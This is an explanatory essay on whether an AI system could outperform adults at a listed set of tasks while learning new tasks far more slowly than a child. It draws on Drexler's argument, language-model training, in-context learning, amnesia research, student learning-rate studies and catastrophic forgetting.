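# Whether an AI could be superintelligent by definition and still learn more slowly than a child

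## Skill, learning and how AI systems get both

People call an expert intelligent for what she can do, such as diagnosing a rare disease or finding the gap in a proof, but they call a child intelligent for how quickly he learns, even though he does nothing yet at a high level. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler's 2018 talk on advanced AI, applies this distinction to machines. Skill, or competence, is how well a system performs a task now, without further training. Learning speed is how quickly it becomes good at a task it could not do before. A figure for learning speed always needs a unit, because a learner that needs few attempts may still take many hours or a lot of computation.

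Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans across virtually all of them. Definitions differ on whether learning counts as part of intelligence. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI by performance alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) includes learning among the ten faculties it proposes for comparing AI systems with adults.

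Could an AI system outperform every adult at the tasks that a definition of superintelligence covers, and still need far more experience than a child to learn something new? If so, should it count as superintelligent, and would learning slowly make it any less dangerous?

### Two hypothetical systems

Two hypothetical systems help clarify the question. Suppose there is a list of 1,000 tasks, from contract law to protein design, each scored on a scale where no adult reaches 100. The **fixed expert** scores 100 out of 100 on every listed task, but needs 10,000 one-hour attempts to become competent at a task that is not on the list. The **fast novice** scores only 20 on the listed tasks, but needs only 10 one-hour attempts to become competent at a new one.

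The standard for "competent" is the same in both cases. Despite its name, the fixed expert can learn, but very slowly. It needs 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, while the fast novice needs little more than a working day. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any existing system. They differ by a factor of five in score and 1,000 in attempts so that the contrast stays visible when other things change.

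### How a model acquires its skill

The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a better one and adjusts the weights slightly, so that a similar input will produce a better output next time. After enough of these adjustments, the weights encode the model's skills, such as translating French or debugging code, without anyone having written rules for them.

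Most developers disclose little about how they do this. An exception is the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team made six openly released models. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, which are the weights and some related values also set by training.

Its training started with pretraining. The team fed the untrained network stretches of text about 8,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the network had to predict the next token at each point. The text supplies the right answer, so no person has to label anything. To predict the next line of a chemistry paper or a computer program well, a network has to have picked up some chemistry or some programming on the way. The largest K2 model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific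 literature and text in several languages. Much of the team's pretraining material, about 10 trillion tokens in all, was synthetic, meaning that software wrote it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar scale for another recent model, about 12 trillion tokens.

Pretraining accounts for most of a model's knowledge and general command of language, and for most of the computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The K2 Team then continued with the same next-token exercise on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

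A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing a text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning partly fixes this by training the model further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these examples demonstrate the output the developer wants. For instance, a developer who wants a general model to read X-rays can train it further on a large collection of radiological images. The fine-tuning set can still be large, and the K2 Team used 330 billion tokens at this stage.

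Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of demonstrations. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks whether the answer is correct. The model's experience consists of attempts, as it does for the fixed expert and the fast novice. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, each in a different domain: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. It then merged the weights of the five copies into one model, which took a few minutes and preserved most of each copy's gains. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and the supervised fine-tuning that followed took 8.6 days.

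A developer can also skip much of this effort by training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Those models had already been pretrained, and distillation works only when a stronger model already has the skill, so the figure does not measure how fast AI learns.

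A model's weights usually stay fixed after its developer releases it. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents, attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating them continually. Released models therefore "do not learn in the conventional 'machine learning' sense" as they generate text (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). They lack continual learning, the ability to learn one thing after another during use while keeping earlier skills. As a result, an agent that works out a difficult request today has to start from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, as Tablan and Taylor describe in *Learning on the Job* (2026).

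### What can still change in use

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because its output also depends on its context window, the text that it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, any documents the user supplies, the conversation so far and the model's own working. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens. The K2 Team has since extended the window of its largest model to 512,000 tokens, and Solar Open 2 has a window of a million, enough for several long books.

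Many current models use part of their context window to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This improves their results on hard problems but takes more computation. It is closer to thinking for longer than to learning, because the weights don't change and so the next user doesn't benefit.

Something more like learning happens when the context window contains examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this as "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3. The model picks up a task from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. To set a translation task, for example, one writes a few English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence alone, and the model supplies the French. Brown and colleagues typically gave between 10 and 100 examples, because no more would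 fit. Fine-tuning a model for one task at that time usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best that any system, including fine-tuned ones, had achieved without looking things up. But GPT-3 got most of its score without any examples, and a few quiz questions can't teach the answers to the others, so the examples probably helped it use knowledge it already had. It is harder to explain in this way how GPT-3, in another test, could use a new word in a sentence after seeing a single definition, although its training data included many definitions, so the pattern at least was familiar.

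Brown and colleagues chose the term "in-context learning" to leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the second view, describing in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Either way, the model loses what it picked up once the text is no longer in its context window. A new session starts without the examples unless someone supplies them again.

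Stored notes let an AI system keep lessons from one task to the next. Software around the model records a lesson after each task, searches the records when a similar task comes up, and places the relevant ones in the context window. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent retrieves a written skill, applies it, and revises it based on the result. Tablan and Taylor, who work at The Memory Company, tested stored notes with two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. In one condition the notes drew on whether earlier attempts had succeeded or failed, and in another they drew on corrections. The comparison system could consult reference material but kept no record of its own experience. All the conditions did about equally well on the first trial. Over later trials, the success rate rose for the models with notes and stayed flat for those without. The model itself is frozen, so without the notes it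 would perform as it did at the start.

Normally, only the developer can make lasting changes to a model's weights. After release, developers collect feedback from use and fine-tune the existing model again. This keeps it up to date without repeating all of pretraining, and lets capabilities build up from one round of training to the next. Developers can also carry weights over into a successor. Solar Open 2 started with the compatible core of Solar Open 1's weights and was then trained on 12 trillion tokens. Users may see the system improve over time, but it learns in batches, on the developer's schedule and from data the developer selects.

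Researchers have begun to experiment with models that alter their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint by a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities. The team gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with the usual training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The experiment also did not show continual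 learning, because every session started again from the original weights.

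## The argument that skill and learning speed can come apart

A year after his talk, Drexler turned the distinction between skill and learning into a criticism of how writers define superintelligence. The criticism fills a short chapter of a 2019 technical report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 had both defined a superhuman machine by comparing it with what clever adults can do. Drexler objected that this standard leaves out the capacity to learn. He didn't number his steps, and he didn't ask about slow learners in particular, but his reasoning leads to this argument:

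1. Skill and the capacity to learn are different properties.
2. They separate in fact, because some people and machines exercise a skill without being able to learn, or without learning as they go.
3. Developers can extend an AI system's skill task by task, until it covers every task on a definition's list.
4. The definition counts only performance on that list.

So a system could satisfy the definition and still learn slowly.

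Few people would dispute the first premise, which Drexler repeats in a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning and problem-solving). In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) consider these so different that any way of weighing one against the other involves an arbitrary choice.

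The fourth premise depends on the wording of actual definitions, which need their own section. But Drexler himself argues that a computer system's ability to learn is a capability like any other. If he is right, the list could include "learn an unfamiliar task quickly", and the fixed expert would fail that item. The argument works only for a definition that leaves learning off its list.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that a system doesn't become a fast learner as it gains one skill after another.

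### Expertise without new memories

Drexler begins his case for the second premise by imagining an expert in science or engineering who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She still produces brilliant solutions to problems, and people would still recognise her intelligence. In a later essay, he names the closest real condition, anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new lasting memories of facts and events after an injury or illness.

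The best-known patient is Henry Molaison, or H.M. Surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, the operation did not impair his personality or general knowledge. But he no longer recognised the hospital staff, couldn't find his way to the bathroom and remembered nothing of his daily life there.

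H.M. could still learn in some ways. He built up a mental map of his house by walking through it every day. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days, though he never remembered having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, which most retellings omit. He needed someone to tell him the facts he had forgotten before he could use the skill he had gained.

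Other patients can learn more than simple movements. LSJ, a professional illustrator and skilled amateur violist, developed severe amnesia after a brain infection at 57. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* presents evidence that she could still learn new music. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* reports a comparison with 25 healthy people in which amnesic patients could still learn a variety of skills relevant to everyday activities.

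New words are harder for amnesic adults to learn. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* finds little support for some researchers' hope that these adults could learn words by "fast mapping", or working out a word's meaning from context as young children do. One patient, amnesic for 20 years, scored 0.46 after fast mapping and 0.67 after explicitly studying the same kind of material.

These patients are not quite human versions of the fixed expert, because people with amnesia learn quickly when the learning is unconscious, as *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports. The paper also discusses a theory that would make them nearly fixed experts. It holds that the damage lowers a person's learning rate on every task, so she can no longer store a single event but can still refine a skill over many trials. The more standard explanation is that people have several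 memory systems and amnesia damages only one of them. *Amnesia Associated with Bilateral Hippocampal and Bilateral Basal Ganglia Lesions in Anoxia* reports that a patient whose injury also reached the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, had trouble retaining a practised skill.

Amnesia therefore supports the second premise, but less strongly than Drexler's example suggests. Patients keep old knowledge and skill after losing one important kind of learning, but other kinds often survive. Most of them also acquired their expertise before they fell ill, when they learned at a normal speed, so their cases show that a person can retain skill without much new learning but don't show that a slow learner can become an expert.

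The patient H.C. comes closer to that. She had an abnormal hippocampus from before birth and poor memory for events, yet she grew up with intact general knowledge, according to *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory*. She must have learned facts without a normal memory of encountering them. But the researchers didn't report that she learned them slowly.

### Expertise with fixed weights

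Machines are a clearer case, because a released model normally works with its weights fixed. Drexler describes this as standard practice in AI and gives the example of reinforcement learning, where scores shape a system's behaviour during training but the trained system performs without them. He argues that learning is inherent in human experience, and that people pass on knowledge through instruction and study. AI systems can act without learning, pool the experience of many copies, and pass on a skill as a software download.

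A model with fixed weights still learns from its context window, so it is more like H.M. following the day's instructions than like Drexler's expert who learns nothing. Stored notes strengthen the resemblance because they let the model recover information it would otherwise have lost.

Not learning is also different from learning slowly. Drexler's imagined expert might be unable to learn because of a drug or a permanent defect. If it was a drug, she may learn as fast as anyone once it wears off. Fixed weights are more like the drug, because the developer can unfreeze them and train the model further. A model that performs well while frozen shows that skill doesn't need ongoing learning. It doesn't show how many attempts the model would need to learn something if training resumed, which is what determines whether it learns slowly.

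The better evidence that a skilled learner can be slow is how current models acquired their skill. The largest K2 model, for instance, was trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. A learner can evidently become very capable through an enormous amount of experience, even if it learns little from each piece.

### Whether skilled people learn faster

Critics can reply that skill and learning ability normally go together in people. The student who already knows the most chemistry seems to learn the next topic fastest, and it is natural to suppose that she knows so much because she learns quickly. If this were true of minds in general, a machine with an expert's skill would probably also have an expert's ability to learn.

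In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) asked whether some students learn faster than others. They used 27 datasets from online practice systems. Lee, Lichand and colleagues (2026), in *The “Astonishing Regularity” Revisited*, counted 1.3 million practice interactions from nearly 7,000 learners in these datasets. The students were taking mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. Koedinger's team divided each course into small skills and counted every task that required a skill as one opportunity to practise it. When students made mistakes, the software gave them further instruction.

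For a single skill, the statistical model has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

Here *p* is the student's chance of answering correctly, and *T* is how many times she has already practised the skill. Her starting level is *a*, and she gains *b* from each practice opportunity. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 when the chance of a correct answer is 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 1.4 at 80%. The model splits both *a* and *b* into an average, a part specific to the student and a part specific to the skill, so the researchers could estimate how much students differ in *a* and in *b*.

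They found that students differed a lot in their starting accuracy. After lectures and readings but before practice, average accuracy was about 65%, with roughly 55% for the lower half of students and 75% for the upper half. Students differed much less in how much they gained from practice. Accuracy typically rose by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points, with each practice opportunity.

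*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (2024) applied the same model to more than 15,000 students using the mathematics tutoring program MATHia. In six topics, the gap in learning rate between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was only about 4% to 26% of the average rate. The gap in starting level was equivalent to two to seven practice opportunities. The researchers cautioned that the model is very new and that some of its other estimates were imprecise.

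*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* provides even more direct evidence on whether skill and learning speed go together. It analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with better mathematical preparation started ahead on the topics that involved a lot of mathematics, but how fast students improved on those topics barely depended on their preparation.

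These results undercut the inference that a student who knows more also learns faster. The Hechinger Report's *The Myth of the Quick Learner* quotes Koedinger as saying that students start and end in different places but are "making progress at the same rates". On this view, a student who is ahead in chemistry may simply have had more practice, at home or in earlier courses.

However, the result depends on how one measures learning speed. Suppose competence means 80% accuracy and every student gains 0.1 in log-odds with each practice opportunity. A student who starts at 75% reaches competence in about three opportunities, while one who starts at 55% needs about twelve. Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, contrasts students who need three or four opportunities with others who need 13, although the model gives them the same learning rate. He also objects that the calculation ignores what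 students learned from the lectures and readings. A student who learned most of the material that way would appear to start at a higher level.

The number of attempts needed to reach competence is also the measure that distinguishes the fixed expert from the fast novice. By that measure, the better-prepared students in Koedinger's data do learn faster, because they have less left to learn, even if they don't improve more with each attempt.

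The data have other limits as a test of Drexler's argument. The software gave students immediate feedback and kept them actively engaged, which Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* describes as favourable conditions for learning. Students may differ more under other conditions. The students in the study also all improved at similar rates, so the data include no experts who learn a thousand times more slowly than a novice. The findings of Koedinger and his colleagues can weaken the claim that skill comes from fast learning, but a study of human students can't establish how much skill and learning speed could differ in a machine.

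### From one task to every task

The third premise is about how far developers can extend a system's skill. In his talk, Drexler predicted that AI would automate all human tasks "piecemeal". In his report, he describes how this could happen by picturing tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each AI service covers a range of tasks, like a tile covering part of a floor. Developers add tiles until few gaps remain, and a coordinating system sends each request to the right service. He points out that companies already work in a similar way, since chemists, engineers and financial managers train separately and then combine their work. No single service has to be good at everything, and none has to learn on the job.

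A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows that it is at least logically possible for a system to be skilled and still learn slowly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but only by looking up replies that its programmers had already worked out. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour isn't enough to make something intelligent.

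Now suppose that the table covers the fixed expert's 1,000 tasks instead of conversations, with the best response to every possible input. This machine would score 100 on every task and never learn another one. There is no contradiction in the idea, so skill doesn't logically require any ability to learn. (Block's original machine would even seem to learn. Some of its stored conversations would be ones in which a person explains a new card game and the other party gradually gets the hang of it.)

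But nobody could build Block's table. If the input to a task is only 100 words long, and there are just ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Any real system has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible cases to the rest, and generalising is a large part of learning. The table can have skill without learning only because it never has to generalise. Whether anyone could build a real system that is very skilled but poor at learning is an engineering question, and there are three reasons to doubt it.

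### New tasks

The first problem is that new tasks keep appearing that nobody has trained a system to do. A new disease appears, or a government passes a tax law with no precedent, and the list is out of date. Scott Alexander raises a version of this problem in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report. Some domains, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on. People cope by using common sense, which he suggests they have because they understand thousands of other domains.

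Drexler answers that a task that falls into a gap between tiles can go to a metalearning system, which has learned how to train other systems. It produces a new service on demand, though the first use takes extra time, data and computation. If metalearning fails, the task goes to AI research and development systems, which search for new designs and training methods. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler also accepts that some tasks will need AI that can learn "on the fly". He maintains that this learning would be one more service.

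This is a good answer if the question is whether AI as a whole could keep up with new tasks. But AI as a whole keeps up by learning, which happens in the development system rather than in the services that do the work. A system that includes both does learn, perhaps quickly. The finished services alone are highly skilled but don't learn, so they fall behind whenever the world changes.

How far the system falls behind depends on how often new tasks appear and how long it takes to learn them. Suppose ten new tasks appear every year, and copies of the fixed expert immediately begin practising each one full-time. If each task takes five years to learn, about 50 are still unfinished at any moment, equal to 5% of the original list of 1,000. People who learn faster would outperform the system on those tasks in the meantime. The system might still meet a definition that requires superiority at "virtually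 all" tasks. If 100 new tasks appeared every year, about 500 would be unfinished, and it would be hard to describe the system as better than people at virtually everything.

A defender of the argument could also reply that most new tasks aren't completely new. A lawyer reading an unprecedented tax law already knows how to read laws. The more new tasks resemble old ones, the less the fixed expert has to learn. But this reply depends on skill carrying over to unlisted tasks, and a system whose skills carried over easily wouldn't need 10,000 attempts.

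### Jobs that people learn while doing them

A second difficulty is that many jobs take months, and much of the work is learning. A manager who takes over a failing department has to find out which figures to trust, who knows what, and why the last plan failed. No course could have taught her these things, because they are facts about one department in one year. Even if H.M. had known a great deal about management, he couldn't have done her job, because he would have had to start again each day. Drexler's amnesic expert is convincing because she works on problems that can be solved in one sitting.

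Training for such jobs is also slow. If a project takes six months, a learner gets two final results a year, and the fixed expert's 10,000 attempts would take 5,000 years.

Drexler would answer that machines don't have to learn one at a time. If a thousand copies of a system do similar work, the developer collects a thousand times as much experience in the same period and trains an improved version for all of them. His example is Tesla, which was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A single training process could draw on the whole fleet's driving experience. With 10,000 copies, gathering the 5,000 years of experience would take six months.

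But someone has to find 10,000 departments willing to be run by a system that can't yet do the job. Simulated departments would be easier to find, if developers could make them realistic enough. Long projects also give feedback along the way, and a developer can train a system on the individual steps. A defender can add that no single service has to do the whole job in Drexler's scheme, since a coordinating service can direct other services that do the parts.

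Pooled experience helps most with what workplaces have in common, such as how to read a balance sheet, and less with what is peculiar to a particular department. To learn the latter, the system has to retain what it finds out from the first week to the last. A model with fixed weights might manage this with a long context window or a store of notes. But the system as a whole would then be learning from very little experience, because it would take in facts about the department after meeting them once. If a definition of superintelligence lists jobs that require this, any system that satisfies the definition must learn at least some things quickly.

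### Whether broad training produces a fast learner

The third difficulty is that training a system on enough different tasks may itself make it a fast learner, which the argument tacitly assumes won't happen. GPT-3's in-context learning suggests that it can, since its developers had trained it only to predict text. If this ability keeps growing as training becomes broader, a system that beats every adult at 1,000 tasks might need far fewer than 10,000 attempts to learn the next one.

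An example in Drexler's report shows how this can happen. Researchers train a network to turn each image into a long list of numbers, so that images of similar things get similar lists. To teach it a new kind of object, they store the list for one labelled picture. To label another picture, the system compares its list with the stored ones and uses the label of the closest match. One example is enough because the network learned in training which features of an image matter, so it only has to learn the new object's name.

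Drexler also comes close to conceding the general point. He notes that people can learn from a single example, and he expects algorithms with broad human-level skill to have solved that problem "almost by definition". In his talk, he called it very plausible that there will be general learning algorithms, so he should not be read as predicting the fixed expert. He distinguishes general learning from universal competence, because having a method for learning anything still leaves open what to train a system on. He doubted that training one system on everything at once was even a coherent idea, since organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots have no common measure of success.

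The argument could be defended with a system made of separate specialists. A developer could train 1,000 of them, one for each task, and add a program that passes each request to the right one. None of the specialists would have had broad training, so there is no reason to expect any of them to learn new tasks well. The collection could therefore score 100 on the whole list and still be almost helpless with a new task. Slate Star Codex describes Drexler's future services similarly, as programs that don't do each other's work, just as Photoshop doesn't run spreadsheets.

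Such a collection fits the premises better than it fits the way developers now build AI. Drexler was writing before GPT-3, when separate systems recognised faces, played Go and translated languages. Current models start from one broad round of pretraining, and even the K2 Team's five specialised copies shared that start and ended up as one model. So leading developers are not building the kind of system most likely to be a fixed expert.

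That doesn't settle how fast broadly trained systems learn. The image network needs only one picture of a new animal, but its training would be little help with a new language. Broad training may speed up learning on tasks similar to those a system already knows but leave it slow on others. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, discussed later, can check this.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more general reason to expect AI systems to combine abilities in ways that people don't. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may far exceed people in one domain, fall well below them in another, and make mistakes in its best domain that few people would make.

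Chilson and Schwitzgebel start with animals, whose abilities reflect the environments in which they evolved. Many species are excellent at a few things that matter to them and poor at others that people value. Still, all animals have to find food and get around in the natural world. AI systems don't share even that history. They have a different architecture, run on a different physical substrate, and pursue goals their makers chose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is little reason to expect AI systems to have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

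In image recognition, for example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and a network that had labelled it correctly will now get it wrong. In experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, networks responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. The networks had reached similar answers to people in a different way, so they made different mistakes. This counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the network never understood the picture.

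The same reasoning applies to abilities that go together in people. A person who does well on an IQ test may well be good at other things, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is at best a correlation within one species. Current language models score above the human average on such tests, but that doesn't show they have the rest of a person's abilities. Likewise, even if skilled people learn faster, a skilled machine might not. This is probably the best support for the second premise, because it doesn't depend on finding a person who resembles the fixed expert.

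But it creates a problem for the third premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that an AI with great strengths and real weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. They expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as AI systems are built differently from people. Drexler could reply that an uneven profile isn't permanent, since developers can find each weakness and train it away, and a difference in architecture doesn't show which weaknesses would be hard to train away. But developers would have to find the weaknesses first, and a system that learned as slowly as the fixed expert would need a lot of experience to correct each one.

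## What it means to learn more slowly

The fixed expert needs 1,000 times as many attempts as the fast novice to learn a new task. It could still finish first, because its owner might run 10,000 copies of it at once, while a child has to practise alone. Whether it learns slowly therefore depends on whether we count attempts or elapsed time, and on whether we treat the learner as one copy or all of them together.

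### Four measures of speed

Learning speed is usually measured by the number of attempts or examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner that needs fewer is more sample-efficient. This count can be ambiguous. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes an image-recognition experiment in which a network went through 1,200 labelled pictures 250 times for each task. The count for each task could be either the 1,200 pictures, which someone has to collect, or the 300,000 presentations, which the computer has to process.

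Elapsed time is a different matter. People waiting for a vaccine care how many months the research takes, however many experiments it involves.

Computation and energy largely determine what learning costs. *LIFE* (Lee and Hosangadi, 2026), a proposal for AI that manages data centres, defines learning efficiency as the ability to acquire and integrate new knowledge with minimal data, computation and energy. This definition leaves out elapsed time, which a developer can often shorten by paying for more machines.

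The last measure is retention, meaning how long the new skill lasts and how much of the old skill survives. In-context learning, for instance, is quick but doesn't outlast the session. If the fast novice forgot its new task overnight, it would need another ten hours of practice each day before it could do any work.

### Ten thousand copies at once

Suppose a learner needs *N* attempts of *h* hours each, and *k* copies of it can practise at the same time before they pool what they have learned. If pooling takes no time, then:

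elapsed time = (*N* / *k*) × *h*

The fixed expert needs 10,000 one-hour attempts. With 10,000 copies, it finishes in about an hour, while a single fast novice takes ten hours. With 1,000 copies, the expert takes ten hours too. If each attempt has to build on the last, *k* is 1 and extra copies don't help, so the expert needs 10,000 hours, or about 417 days of practice around the clock.

| Measure | Fixed expert | Fast novice |
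|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10 |
| Elapsed time, one copy of each | 417 days | 10 hours |
| Elapsed time, 10,000 experts and one novice | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Running time added up over all copies | 10,000 hours | 10 hours |

Copying gives a slow learner an advantage over people, but not over a faster learner that can also be copied. The expert wins only because the novice has no copies. If the novice were software too, ten copies of it could also finish in an hour, using a thousandth of the expert's computation.

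The pooling is realistic. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton describes thousands of identical copies of a model that look at different data and share what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

Sharing records of experience is less reliable than averaging weight changes. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by a Google DeepMind team, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list shared experience among the advantages of digital intelligence, but caution that watching another agent may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, if doctors give a strong drug to the sickest patients, hospital records might show that patients who received it died more often. A system that learned from the records alone could wrongly conclude that the drug was harmful.

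Parallel practice works best when even a beginner's attempts are informative. In reading X-rays, for example, each image can come with the right answer, and the order of the images matters little. Parallel practice works badly when a learner has to succeed at one stage before it can see the next. If players must finish the first level of a computer game to see the second, 10,000 beginners playing for an hour may learn nothing about the second level. Most training falls between these extremes. A hundred rounds of 100 simultaneous attempts would take the fixed expert 100 hours, or about four days.

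Farming has some tasks that can be done in parallel and others that must be done in sequence. With enough fields, a researcher can test 10,000 fertiliser mixtures in one growing season. But breeding a new variety of wheat takes at least one season per generation, because each generation grows from the seeds of the last.

A faster computer can speed up successive attempts if they consist only of thinking or simulation. If the fixed expert did an hour's work in a minute, 10,000 hour-long attempts in a row would take about a week. Genewein and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for processes that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Experiments on these take as long as the real process does. A central bank's work is especially hard to learn this way, because there is only one economy to practise on.

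Running more copies or using faster machines doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed. If an hour of running time costs one dollar, learning a new task costs $10,000 for the expert and $10 for the novice. The difference is small for a skill that millions of customers will use, because the developer pays for it once. It matters more when a single office needs the skill for a single project.

### Who the learner is

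Suppose a tax office introduces a new form and people want a language model to fill it in. The released model may do well at once by following the instructions, but by itself it never gains a lasting skill, however many attempts it makes. The same model with stored notes may need only one attempt and a correction to learn the task. The developer could instead fine-tune the weights on thousands of completed forms. That takes more examples and more time, but every copy of the model would then have the skill.

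The learner could be the released model, the model with its notes and tools, or the developer's whole training process. Lee and Hosangadi similarly distinguish learning inside a model from learning by an agent through external memory, context and tools. The second kind is possible even for users without access to the weights.

The developer's process can be the slowest of the three when measured by computation. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers most commonly incorporated a substantial amount of new data by discarding the old network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together. Each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars in computation.

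People are easier to classify than AI systems because the same brain does a job and learns from it. This makes it easy to compare a child with the wrong part of an AI system. A remark by Genewein and colleagues about AIXI, a theoretical agent, helps to avoid that mistake. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities with each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as an upper limit on how well any agent can learn.

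Genewein and colleagues argue that one should compare AIXI with a model's architecture and training algorithm, not with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience. To compare it fairly with a trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data.

Two comparisons with a child are reasonable. We could compare an untrained network and its training algorithm with a newborn, and count everything each learns from then on. Or we could compare a trained model with a seven-year-old on a task that is new to both, and let each use what it already knows. It would be unfair to compare the trillions of tokens in a model's pretraining with the ten minutes a seven-year-old takes to learn a card game, because that leaves out the child's first seven years.

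### Learning without forgetting

A learner's plasticity is its capacity to keep changing in response to new experience. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general definition, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. By this definition, even a model with fixed weights has some plasticity, since its output depends on its prompt. But an agent can be plastic in this sense without learning, as a machine would be if it repeated whatever it last heard and never got better at anything.

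Researchers who study neural networks usually treat learning ability more narrowly, as how well a network improves with further training. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old skills. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one task can damage another.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model with 1.3 billion parameters forgot as it learned new facts. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, each in many different wordings, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when they had adjusted all the weights, and by 71% when they had used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights.

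Their own method limited the drop to 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. They replaced part of the network with a memory of one million slots. For each new fact, training changed only the few hundred slots that the fact activated much more strongly than ordinary text does.

A learner that changes easily tends to forget what it knew, but protecting its old knowledge tends to make it learn less. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, which Carpenter and Grossberg studied in the 1980s. When Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate or let more weights change, their model learned more and forgot more, until the changes became so large that it learned less and forgot even more.

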